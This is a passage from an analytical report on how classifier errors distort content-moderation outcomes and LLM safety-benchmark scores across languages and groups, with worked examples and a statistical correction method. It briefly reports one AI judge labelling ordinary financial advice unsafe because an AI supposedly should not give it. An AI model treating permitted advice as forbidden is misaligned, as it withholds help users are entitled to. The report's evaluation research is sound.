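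The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. It told the court about 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said Meta had treated it unfairly too. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors differed by candidate, which it saw as evidence against Meta's explanation.

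The prosecutors' argument is weaker than it sounds, because a technical fault can unintentionally affect one group more than another, as with NSFW-T's high false positive rate for Chicano English. No one has published the share of each candidate's permitted posts that Meta restricted, which would settle whether there was a disparity. Lula won the runoff with 51.8% of the valid votes. By early November, the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

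### Failures outside English and the 13% figure

Meta employees told The Guardian in November 2026 that the company's AI systems handle nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, and often remove posts they shouldn't. They said affected users now find it harder to get these mistakes fixed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The employees were in a position to notice a disparity between groups, but their account includes no error rates for any language. They may also be inclined to judge the new systems harshly because colleagues have lost their jobs to them.

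Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The count may have risen because Meta made more mistakes, removed more accounts that broke the rules, or had more of its takedowns reported to the group.

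Meta answered that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Both figures can be correct even if the employees are right about other languages. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes at the same rate in every language. If AI made 20% fewer mistakes than they did on nine tenths of posts and 50% more on the remaining tenth, the overall change would be

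0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87,

which is exactly 13% fewer mistakes. A speaker of one of the languages in that last tenth would still be worse off than before.

### Hate speech that stays online

Harm that a platform misses is less visible than a wrongful ban, because nobody receives a notice about it. Some of the best recent evidence comes from people who reported a post and then disputed the platform's decision to leave it up. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, they can take the dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The centre's staff judged whether each decision followed the platform's own policies.

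| Disputed decision | Cases reviewed | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Left up after a report of hate speech | 1,433 | 70% |
| Left up, all policies | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed as hate speech | 77 | 45% |
| Removed, all policies | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspended | under 150 | 35% |

These percentages cover only decisions that people chose to dispute, so they are not error rates. They also combine decisions by software with decisions by people. But the 70% represents 1,006 pieces of content that the reviewers judged to have broken a platform's hate speech rules and that stayed up even after someone had reported them. The platforms had also wrongly removed 35 of the 77 items taken down as hate speech.

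The table leaves out most of the disputes. In 7,378 cases, mainly account suspensions, the platform did not supply the content, and Appeals Centre Europe decided for the user by default. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The 35% figure for suspensions therefore comes from a small and possibly unusual set of cases.

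Many of the disputes about hate speech came from organisations that collect examples of it. The Slovak association digiQ submitted attacks on Roma, LGBTQI+ people, migrants, Muslims and Jews, nearly all in Slovak. The reviewers found that 84% of the posts they examined broke the platform's hate speech policy. In disputes from the Polish association NEVER AGAIN, mostly in Polish, the reviewers overruled the platform 64% of the time. Each association chose its own examples, so these figures don't show that platforms moderate Slovak worse than Polish. Showing that would require taking comparable samples of posts in both languages and measuring the share of hate speech the platforms missed in each.

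Winning a dispute often changes nothing, because the decisions are not binding. After Liverpool played Galatasaray in March 2026, another organisation submitted hundreds of disputes about racist content on Instagram, including many comments comparing Black footballers to monkeys. The reviewers overruled Meta in all 20 cases they had examined, but several of the posts remained online. Platforms had received more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from digiQ, NEVER AGAIN and a third organisation, but the reviewers knew of only a handful that they had carried out.

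*Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from the internet-rights organisation APC, gives an older example of what can happen when a company cuts its safety staff. Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in 2022 and dismantled much of its trust and safety operation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that use of derogatory terms for gay men then rose by 58%, and use of those for transgender people by 62%. The counts include any harmless uses of these words, and X had also reinstated suspended accounts and changed its approach to moderation, so the increase cannot be attributed to classifier errors alone.

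APC also argues that Meta's past moderation failures have repeatedly allowed online abuse to turn into offline persecution in the Global South. If that is right, a platform with the same false negative rate in two countries could do far more harm in the one where violence is already likely.

### Whether disagreement and error reduce trust

Experiments give fairly good evidence that people think less of a moderation system when they disagree with its decisions. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each about real posts that other users had disagreed about. The researchers chose at random whether each post was removed or left up, and told participants that the decision came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants learned only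 afterwards that the decisions were invented.

The participants rated the legitimacy of each process, meaning its right to make such decisions, by answering five questions about matters such as trust and fairness. On the combined scale, which spans 20 points, they rated a process about 7.4 points higher when they strongly agreed with its outcome than when they strongly disagreed. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms. The difference between algorithms and contractors was too small to distinguish from chance.

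This supports the idea that both wrong flags and missed harm reduce trust, since the random decisions went in both directions. But the study measured disagreement, using posts on which people disagree about the right answer. A racist whose post a classifier correctly removes will also disagree with the decision, so more accurate moderation would not necessarily make everyone trust it more.

Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, surveyed 3,000 Americans in summer 2023. Each person rated the legitimacy of 20 descriptions of who might decide whether online content was harmfully misleading, and was told to assume they disagreed with the decision. On a seven-point scale, a panel of three experts in the relevant field scored about 4.2, an algorithm 3.0 and a coin flip 2.8. A jury of 30 ordinary people matched the experts if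 it represented the population, had passed a test of news knowledge and could discuss the case.

Republicans and Democrats gave algorithms similarly low scores. But participants never saw an actual decision and had to imagine a bad one. The result shows that when people disagree with a decision, they give an algorithm less benefit of the doubt than they give experts, but it leaves open how they would rate an algorithm that was usually right.

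### When people trust algorithms as much as moderators

An April 2020 experiment with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal found no such disadvantage (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021, *Common sense or censorship*). Each participant saw a post containing either profanity or hate speech, followed by a notice that a moderator had removed it. The moderator was either a named employee or an algorithm called ModerHate. Some notices gave a specific reason, some linked to the community guidelines and some gave no further explanation.

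Participants rated the algorithm and the employee about equally for trust, fairness and legitimacy. They considered the algorithm more transparent, mainly when the notice gave no explanation. The post's content mattered more than who removed it, and people in all three countries found it fairer to remove hate speech than profanity. Linking to the guidelines slightly lowered trust compared with giving no explanation.

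These results may differ from those of Martel and colleagues because the algorithm in the three-country experiment had correctly identified profanity or hate speech. Gonçalves and colleagues point to earlier research showing that people punish algorithms more than humans for mistakes, so a wrong removal might have produced a gap. But Pan's participants disagreed with many decisions and still rated algorithms and contractors about the same. The studies also compared algorithms with different kinds of moderators, and perhaps people trust experts more than algorithms but see little difference between an algorithm and an ordinary paid moderator.

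Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content* reports an experiment with 676 people, which found that users may trust AI as much as human editors to flag hate speech and content about suicide. Trust was higher when people thought of machines as accurate and objective, and lower when they thought of them as unable to make subjective judgements. Participants who could add their own terms to the list of words the AI used trusted it as much as a human editor. Adding a word might increase trust without making the classifier more accurate, which is a reason to be cautious about using trust as a measure of quality.

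Most participants in these studies were bystanders. The Hansons, who lost a business, would probably react more strongly than someone reading about a stranger's post. Gonçalves and colleagues cite two studies of users' behaviour. One found that automated moderation tools were a likely cause of falling participation on Wikipedia. The other found no difference in later posting between users who received explanations from an algorithm and those who received them from a person.

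### Reactions to unequal error rates

Caring about gaps in error rates is different from minding a decision one dislikes. In *Public Support for Misinformation Interventions Depends On Perceived Fairness, Effectiveness, and Intrusiveness*, King, Phillips and Carley (2026) asked 1,010 American social media users about measures such as labelling false posts, removing them or banning repeat sharers. People's support for a measure was more strongly associated with how fair they thought it was than with how effective or intrusive they thought it was. Labels were more popular than removals and bans.

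The survey did not tell people about any errors, so it does not show that unequal error rates reduce support by seeming unfair. "Fair" could also mean politically neutral or proportionate to the offence, and people may call a measure fair because they already support it. The participants were online workers who volunteered, so they may not represent the public.

The closest test of how people respond to unequal error rates comes from outside moderation. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and told them the site was trying out an algorithm to decide who earned a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to exclusive tasks that often pay more. Some workers read that the algorithm's error rates were similar across demographic groups, while others read that they were high for protected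 groups. Each worker then received a random "pass" or "fail".

Workers rated the algorithm as fairer when the groups' error rates were similar. Passing affected their ratings more, and people who passed could rate even a very biased algorithm as fairer than people who failed rated an unbiased one. The personal result had less influence on the ratings of people with more years of education. Biased error rates lowered perceived fairness more when the description was more transparent about how the algorithm worked or mentioned that an outside company had developed it.

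If people react to moderation in the same way, publishing an error gap would make a classifier seem less fair mostly to those who had already lost posts. Even in a group with an FPR of 3.8%, the classifier passes more than 96% of harmless posts, so members who post rarely may never notice a problem. A survey of all users could then find high trust in a classifier that repeatedly removes harmless posts by a small minority. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that anyone who evaluates fairness through users' feedback must allow for the effect of favourable results on that feedback.

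No participants in these experiments saw a moderation classifier's error rates by group or were asked to judge an AI safety score. The claim that unequal errors reduce trust in moderation or in safety scores is therefore an inference from how people react to decisions they dislike and to biased algorithms in other settings. The inference is weaker for safety scores because their readers normally see neither the model's answers nor the judge's decisions, whereas a user can see that a harmless post has disappeared. A judge's mistakes would probably affect readers' trust only if someone found and published them.

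## How classifier errors distort reported safety scores

A judge's wrong flags raise the unsafe rate it reports, and its misses lower it. If *r* is the true unsafe rate, then

reported unsafe rate = (1 − FNR) × *r* + FPR × (1 − *r*).

The first term is the share of answers that are unsafe and caught, and the second is the share that are safe but wrongly flagged.

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot in two languages and collects 10,000 answers in each. The classifier that judges the answers wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones in both languages, but it misses 10% of the unsafe ones in language A and 40% in language B.

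| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 600 | 900 |
| Unsafe answers the judge flags | 540 | 540 |
| Safe answers the judge flags | 470 | 455 |
| True unsafe rate | 6% | 9% |
| Reported unsafe rate | 10.1% | 9.95% |

The chatbot gives unsafe answers 50% more often in language B, but the reported scores make it look slightly safer in that language. The reported difference is too small to be statistically significant, so a careful reader would conclude that the chatbot is about equally safe in both languages. With a million answers in each language, the difference would become significant, and the reader would wrongly conclude that the chatbot is safer in language B.

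### How a gap can appear, disappear or reverse

The reported unsafe rate equals FPR + *r* × (1 − FNR − FPR), where *r* is the true unsafe rate and FPR and FNR are the judge's false positive and false negative rates. A model that never gives an unsafe answer therefore has a reported rate equal to the FPR. If the judge has the same error rates in both languages, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR). With an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10% in both, a true gap of 3 percentage points would appear as 2.55 points. With an FNR of 40% in both, it would appear as 1.65 points. Equal error rates shrink the gap but keep its direction, as long as the FPR and FNR add up to less than 100%.

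Differential error can do much more. In each row below, the first figure is for language A and the second for language B.

| Effect on the gap | True unsafe rate | Judge's FPR | Judge's FNR | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created | 6%, 6% | 5%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 10.1%, 14.8% |
| Hidden | 6%, 9% | 5%, 5% | 10%, 38% | 10.1%, 10.1% |
| Reversed | 6%, 9% | 5%, 5% | 10%, 40% | 10.1%, 9.95% |

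As with overall accuracy, wrong flags affect the reported score far more than misses do when most answers are safe. Misses alone could produce the 4.7-point gap in the first row only if the judge's FNR differed by 78 points between the languages.

Unequal error rates can also distort comparisons between models, as they can between languages. A refusal that mentions weapons can trigger a classifier, so the classifier may have a higher false positive rate for a model that explains its refusals at length than for one that declines in a single sentence.

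Some tests give an attacker many tries at each harmful request and count the model as beaten if the judge flags any of the answers. Each extra try adds another chance of a false flag. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers and its mistakes are independent, 100 safe answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one flag. A model tested with 100 tries per request would therefore look far worse than an equally safe model tested with one.

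### When the filter and the judge miss the same answers

A judge's error rates may also change when a filter is added. Suppose a model would give 1,000 unsafe answers in a test of 10,000, and a filter blocks 800 of them. Users would see the other 200, so the filtered product's true unsafe rate is 2%. If the judge misses 20% of unsafe answers without the filter, it may miss a different share of these 200, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the filter.

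| Overlap between the judge's and the filter's misses | Unsafe answers the judge catches | Contribution to the reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 160 of 200 | 1.6% |
| Large | 40 of 200 | 0.4% |
| Complete | 0 of 200 | 0% |

The judge's false negative rate on unfiltered answers is 20% in all three rows, but on the answers that reach users it is 20%, 80% or 100%. A developer who validated the judge on unfiltered answers would not notice the difference. To detect it, the developer has to measure the judge's false negative rate on answers that have passed the filter.

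The filter and the judge flag the same answers if they are the same classifier at the same threshold. Two different guard models could also flag many of the same answers if they were trained on similar data. In that case, adding the filter would lower the reported rate partly by removing answers the judge can recognise as harmful.

### Early evidence from toxicity scores

Researchers encountered this problem before guard models were common, when they measured a language model's safety by scoring its output with a toxicity classifier such as Perspective API. Welbl and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that fairly simple interventions could greatly reduce automatic toxicity scores, but also made the models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. After strong interventions, human raters often disagreed with the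 high toxicity scores that remained.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu and colleagues (2021) found a similar loss for African American English and text that mentions minority identities. They attributed it to toxicity datasets in which such language is misleadingly associated with toxicity, much as the word "gay" was in the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied.

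The raters' disagreement is partly expected, because precision falls as harm becomes rarer. With a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%, the share of flags that are wrong rises from a third when 10% of a model's texts are toxic to 85% when only 1% are. At that point, a developer who keeps trying to lower the score is mostly removing harmless text. If the classifier wrongly flags some groups' language more often, those groups lose the most harmless text.

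### How often judges are wrong

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges on 596 model answers to harmful requests. The answers came from HarmBench, a widely used public safety benchmark, and three people had labelled each one. One judge was the classifier that HarmBench's developers trained for this task. The other three were small general-purpose language models that Gao prompted to judge whether an answer complied with the request.

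By majority vote, the human annotators considered about 45% of the answers harmful. The precision, recall and accuracy that Gao reports imply these error rates and unsafe rates:

| Judge | FNR | FPR | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 3% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 35% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94% | 1% | 3% |

The same 596 answers could produce an unsafe rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the judge. Precision alone would not have revealed the problem. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision of the four judges, at 94%, because it flagged only about 50 answers and nearly all of them were harmful.

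The three general-purpose models are small by current standards, and Gao did not adjust the instructions to improve their results, so the figures are weak evidence about the best judges now available. The HarmBench classifier may also have had an advantage, because its developers had created this set of answers to validate it. Still, if an FPR of 16% applied to a safe model with a true unsafe rate of 2%, the classifier would report about 18%. In practice, the reported rate would probably be lower, because a very safe model gives many plain refusals, which are easier to judge.

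The same classifier did far worse in a larger audit. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers from four open models to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The requests were sent either directly or with one of several kinds of attack, which try to get past a model's safety training. On equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four well-known judges were right only slightly more than half the time on average.

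This result applies to an unusually difficult set of answers. Labelling everything would have cost too much, so the researchers first ran another judge, StrongREJECT, and had people label only the answers it flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 answers are plain refusals that a judge passes correctly, and it classifies 55% of the remaining 1,000 correctly. Its overall accuracy would be 95.5%, even though it is close to guessing on the hard cases.

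Because of this selection, the audit also cannot measure what share of all harmful answers each judge would miss. Nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT did not flag, so the harmful ones among them are missing from the data. The audit can still show that the other judges often fail to separate StrongREJECT's correct flags from its mistakes.

The paper gives contradictory figures for how many of StrongREJECT's flags were right. It reports 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but these percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 is 21.6% of the 6,642 answers. The paper also notes that the number of answers falls as the human harm rating rises from 1 to 5, which fits the counts. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the labelled flags were wrong, rather than the roughly one in five that the printed percentages imply.

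A strict definition of harm is unlikely to explain so many wrong flags, because the annotators counted an answer as harmful even if the model only partly complied, or tried to comply but gave instructions that would not work. But many answers in the sample came from attacks that had thousands of tries, so StrongREJECT's precision could be much higher in an ordinary test.

More important for comparisons, the judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the answers. When models were asked directly, the HarmBench classifier judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers correctly and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The researchers had balanced harmful and harmless answers for each model, so different base rates cannot explain this gap. Accuracy also varied by type of attack and by subject. Such differential errors can change which model or attack looks worst. In one of the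 paper's examples, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers accounted for answers wrongly flagged as harmful.

Changing the threshold would not have helped much. For one judge, JailJudge, the AUC on Llama's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. Schwinn and colleagues propose testing models only on the 41 requests where judges are most often right, which raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%. They picked those requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new answers may be lower. Such a test would also leave out the kinds of harm that are hardest to recognise.

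### Judges in different languages

The best evidence that a judge's standards can change with the language comes from scores for answer quality. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight evaluators the same questions and answers in 23 languages, professionally translated. Four were language models that rated answers from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, which developers train to score answers so that another model can learn from the scores.

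Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic versions tended to get the highest scores, and English, Italian, French and Spanish versions the lowest. For the language models, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring languages differed by about half a point. Among the reward models, languages with less text on the web got higher scores (a rank correlation of −0.81 between score and share of web pages).

In every language, the evaluators still usually ranked the better of two answers higher, often more than 90% of the time. As with group Y in the earlier example, the ranking was good but all the scores were shifted. When the researchers accepted every answer that scored above the overall median, acceptance rates differed between languages by more than 40 percentage points. On the safety questions, one reward model accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

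Zhou, Resck and colleagues conclude that a safety filter using such scores would miss more harm in languages with less training text. This is largely an inference, because their evaluators scored how good an answer was, not whether it was harmful. A median threshold also produces larger differences in percentage points than a filter that rejects only a few answers, though the relative effect could be larger with such a filter. If scores follow a bell curve and a filter rejects the lowest 5%, raising every score by half a standard deviation would cut the rejected share to 1.6%.

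The researchers suspect that models give higher scores when they are less certain about a text. Uncertainty was associated with higher scores, but scores still differed by language after the researchers controlled for uncertainty.

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge the safety of the same answers in English, French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

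For answers about violence and other overt harms, agreement between the judges, measured by alpha, was 0.60 in English, about the same in French and Arabic, 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. Yet the judges gave the same verdict in roughly 90% of comparisons in every language. Most of these answers were safe refusals, so judges could agree often by calling nearly everything safe. They agreed much less about which answers were unsafe, especially in Hindi and Telugu.

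On advice in fields such as finance, the judges agreed about safety no more often than chance would predict in any language, including English. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of this advice unsafe on the grounds that an AI system should not give it, while the others mostly accepted it. This disagreement was about policy rather than language. A single judge could also change its verdict when only the language changed. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated a Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked a warning, but rated the English original safe even though it lacked the same warning.

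Each language had only 56 answers about overt harms, so a few verdicts could account for much of the drop in alpha. Google Translate produced the other five versions and may have changed some meanings. The judges were less consistent in Hindi and Telugu, but without human labels the study can't show whether they missed more harm or wrongly flagged more answers.

### Evidence that comparisons can survive

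Other studies compared judges with people in several languages and found closer agreement. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in twelve South Asian languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. Bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 of the 60,000 answers, and their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.64. Like alpha, kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.67.

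GPT-4o labeled each answer as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Its agreement with the annotators had a kappa of 0.64, which implies that it matched them about 76% of the time, given how often it used each label. That is respectable for a single label, but the study's main finding depends on twelve labels at once. For the same prompt and model, GPT-4o gave the answers in all twelve languages the same label only 12.8% of the time.

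Suppose a model behaved identically in all twelve languages and the judge labelled each answer correctly 76% of the time. If the judge's mistakes were independent, all twelve labels would be correct only about 4% of the time. Its mistakes probably cluster on difficult prompts, which would make full agreement more common, but judge error could still account for much of the inconsistency that Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute to the models.

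They also checked 400 cases for errors and report 8.25% false negatives and 3.8% false positives, with harmful answers missed in languages with less training text. These percentages appear to be shares of all 400 cases rather than an FNR and an FPR, so they cannot be used in the equation.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, found that an AI judge agreed with native speakers almost equally well in English (a kappa of 0.66), Korean (0.63) and Chinese (0.65). This is evidence against a general decline in judge accuracy outside English, but the judge was choosing the more helpful of two answers, and a different model judged harm. Only one person per language labelled about 100 comparisons, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. All three languages also have plenty of training text, so the result may not extend to languages with less.

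*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether judge errors could change a ranking of models. Its prompts are about local harms in ten countries and are written in each country's main language. GPT-5.2 judged the answers and agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of 700 answers from seven of the countries. In each of 1,000 simulations, the researchers changed labels at random, at rates based on the observed disagreements, and ranked the models again. The new rankings stayed close to the original, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98.

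Two features of the test make this result unsurprising. The models' average unsafe rates differed widely, from 2.8% to 98.8%. Also, if random changes affect every model's labels at the same rates, they pull the reported rates closer together but are not expected to change their order. A judge that missed more harm from one model than from another could still change the order. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations do not rule out systematic bias.

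Judge error matters more when the gap between two countries' scores is small. The average unsafe rate was 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates and 34.5% for the United States. If both true rates were about 34.5%, the judge's false positive rate would have to be about 34 points higher in Arabic to produce that gap on its own, so judge error is unlikely to explain all of it. The average rates for France (43.6%) and India (42.2%) differ by only 1.4 points, and a difference of less than 3 points in the false positive rate could create that gap. The prompts also differed between countries, so even an accurate gap would not isolate the effect of language.

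A low unsafe rate can also be accurate but misleading. CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, had an unsafe rate of only 8.0% on the French prompts, but 62.9% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent. A judge limited to the labels "safe" and "unsafe" would correctly mark most of those answers as safe. Choi and colleagues avoid confusing them with proper refusals, which made up the remaining 29.1%, by counting the two separately.

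Replacing the judge is another way to test a comparison. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which part of a harmful request is in English and which is in Chinese or Spanish. Two judges from different companies scored every answer. In the main analysis of two models, changing the judge changed the differences between versions of a request by at most 1.1 percentage points and never reversed them.

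The unsafe rates themselves varied much more between judges. In the pilot study, one judge gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an unsafe rate of 6.4% and the other 17.4% on the same answers. The second judge flagged nearly all the answers the first had flagged, plus 266 others, which suggests it had a lower threshold. If a judge is equally strict with both versions of a request, its strictness affects both rates and partly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

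In the main study, two people labelled 185 answers, and the two judges matched the final human labels on whether an answer was unsafe in 178 and 177 cases. But when almost no answers were unsafe, the judges hardly agreed on which ones were. Of 2,691 answers from GPT-5.4-mini, one judge flagged 5 and the other flagged 19, with only one answer flagged by both. They still agreed on 99.2% of answers because both passed nearly all of them. For a model this safe, a small difference in the reported unsafe rate may be entirely judge error.

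This stability is also limited evidence about language bias, because English, Chinese and Spanish all have plenty of training text. No study described here measured a judge's FPR and FNR for harm separately in each language, with enough unsafe answers in each to compare them. Without those figures, we can't tell whether a reported gap between languages is real.

### Why agreement between judges is not enough

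In the example at the start of this section, suppose a second judge misses the same 360 unsafe answers in language B and wrongly flags the same safe answers. The two judges would agree on all 20,000 answers, and language B would score as slightly safer under both. Their agreement would show that the result does not depend on which of the two the developer chose, but it would not show that either judge is right.

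AI judges sometimes agree more with each other than with people. Choi and colleagues compared three judges on 500 answers from five countries. The kappa between Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B was 0.84, while the kappas between those two judges and the human annotators were 0.59 and 0.69. A shared bias would produce this pattern, but the figures do not prove one, because both judges might have applied the written criteria more consistently than the annotators did.

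Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously but often contradicted the human labels. They also measured how accurate the fourth of their four judges was on answers that the other three had misjudged. If the judges' mistakes were independent, the fourth would have been about as accurate as usual, but one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% and another's from 59% to 30%.

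Shared mistakes also limit how much a panel of judges can reduce errors. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of answers and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 10.4% of answers. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong on 20%.

### Wrong labels in the benchmark

When every judge contradicts a human label, the label may be wrong. Schwinn and colleagues checked 90 labelling assignments from outside workers and agreed with 95% of them. At that rate, more than 200 of the 4,272 labels those workers supplied would be wrong. These errors would be concentrated among the cases that every judge seemed to get wrong, so human mistakes could explain some of the judges' apparent shared failure.

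Even a small share of wrong labels can greatly distort a judge's measured error rates. Suppose 600 of 10,000 answers are unsafe and a judge classifies every answer correctly, but annotators mistakenly label 60 of the unsafe answers as safe and 2% of the safe answers (188) as unsafe. The benchmark then contains 728 answers labelled unsafe, and the judge classifies 188 of them as safe. Its measured FNR is about 26%, although its true FNR is zero.

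Wrong labels can also make a judge look more accurate than it is, for example when it makes the same mistakes about dialect as the annotators. Using more than one annotator helps reveal careless mistakes, but not mistakes they all share. In *XL-SafetyBench*, one person per country labelled the answers used to validate the judge, so when the two disagree, the data don't show which was wrong.

Developers can correct a benchmark's labels and score their models again, but their choice of which labels to recheck can favour one model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and two guard models each classify 90% of the items correctly, making mistakes unrelated to the errors in the labels. Both would score 86%. One developer then rechecks only the items on which its own model disagrees with the label. It finds 45 of the wrong labels, and its model's score rises to 90.5%. The other five labels stay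 wrong because the model made the same mistakes as the annotators.

On the corrected labels, the second model would score 89.6%, so it would look slightly worse although the two are equally good. If the developer compared its new score with the rival's old one, the apparent lead would be 4.5 points. A developer has an incentive to find the labels that count against its own product. It would be fairer to recheck a random sample, or every item where any compared model's verdict differs from the label, especially if the reviewers did not know which model gave which verdict.

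Judges can also affect which prompts enter a benchmark. Zhou, Yao and colleagues used Claude Haiku 5.5 to check whether translated requests had kept their original intent. It marked 24 English copyright requests as having lost their intent, although they were identical to the originals. No copyright requests remained in the final analysis. Of the 17 chemical and biological requests that reached this check, 14 were dropped because the judge returned no verdict on some of their versions. The published rates therefore provide almost no information about either subject.

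*XL-SafetyBench* included a prompt in its jailbreak test only after a judge had flagged an answer to it from one of three other models as unsafe. If that judge wrongly flagged more safe answers in one language, more ineffective prompts would have entered that language's test, and every model would look safer in that language even if the final judge made no mistakes.

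## Estimating safety scores and error gaps for each group

Once people have labelled some of a model's answers, a developer can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct the unsafe rate it reported. The correction comes from solving the earlier equation for the true rate:

true unsafe rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is using an imperfect test. The denominator is the rate at which the judge flags unsafe answers minus the rate at which it flags safe ones.

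*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to language models used as judges. It labels correct answers positive, which in a safety test would mean safe answers. The paper's sensitivity is therefore 1 − FPR in the terms used here, its specificity is 1 − FNR, and its true accuracy is 1 minus the unsafe rate.

### Separate and pooled corrections

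In the earlier example of a chatbot tested in two languages, the judge's errors made the chatbot look slightly safer in the language where it was less safe. Correcting the score for each language with the judge's error rates in that language gives the true safety scores.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported unsafe rate | 10.1% | 9.95% |
| Judge's FPR | 5% | 5% |
| Judge's FNR | 10% | 40% |
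| Corrected with the language's own FNR | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Corrected with a pooled FNR of 25% | 7.3% | 7.1% |

A developer who calibrated the judge on a pooled set with equal numbers of unsafe answers from both languages would measure an FNR of 25%. The corrected scores would look more rigorous than the raw ones but would still rank the languages in the wrong order. A pooled correction applies the same formula to every language, so it cannot change their order.

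### How many human labels the correction needs

The calibration set, which both people and the judge have labelled, gives only estimates of the FPR and FNR. The confidence interval has to allow for this as well as for the limited number of answers in the test. With *R* for the reported rate, *r* for the true rate and *n* for the number of answers the judge scored, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

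[*R*(1 − *R*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*s* + *r*² × FNR(1 − FNR)/*u*] / (1 − FNR − FPR)²,

where *s* and *u* are the numbers of safe and unsafe answers in the calibration set. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also add one right and one wrong decision to each calibration count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.

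With 100 safe and 100 unsafe calibration answers in each language, the simple formula gives an unsafe rate of 6% ± 4.8 points for language A and 9% ± 7.3 points for language B. The correction removes the bias, but the intervals are too wide to show which language is less safe. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, because most answers are safe.

It therefore helps to label more safe answers than unsafe ones. Lee and colleagues recommend a pilot of about ten answers of each kind, followed by this approximate division:

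unsafe / safe = [*R* / (1 − *R*)] × √(FNR / FPR).

For 200 labels per language, the rule gives 173 safe and 27 unsafe answers in language A, and 152 safe and 48 unsafe in language B. The margins shrink to 3.7 and 6.3 points. However, people have to read the answers to know which are unsafe, and finding 27 unsafe answers at random in language A would take about 450 labels. Searching only the answers the judge flagged would be quicker, but it would leave out every miss and make the FNR look like zero.

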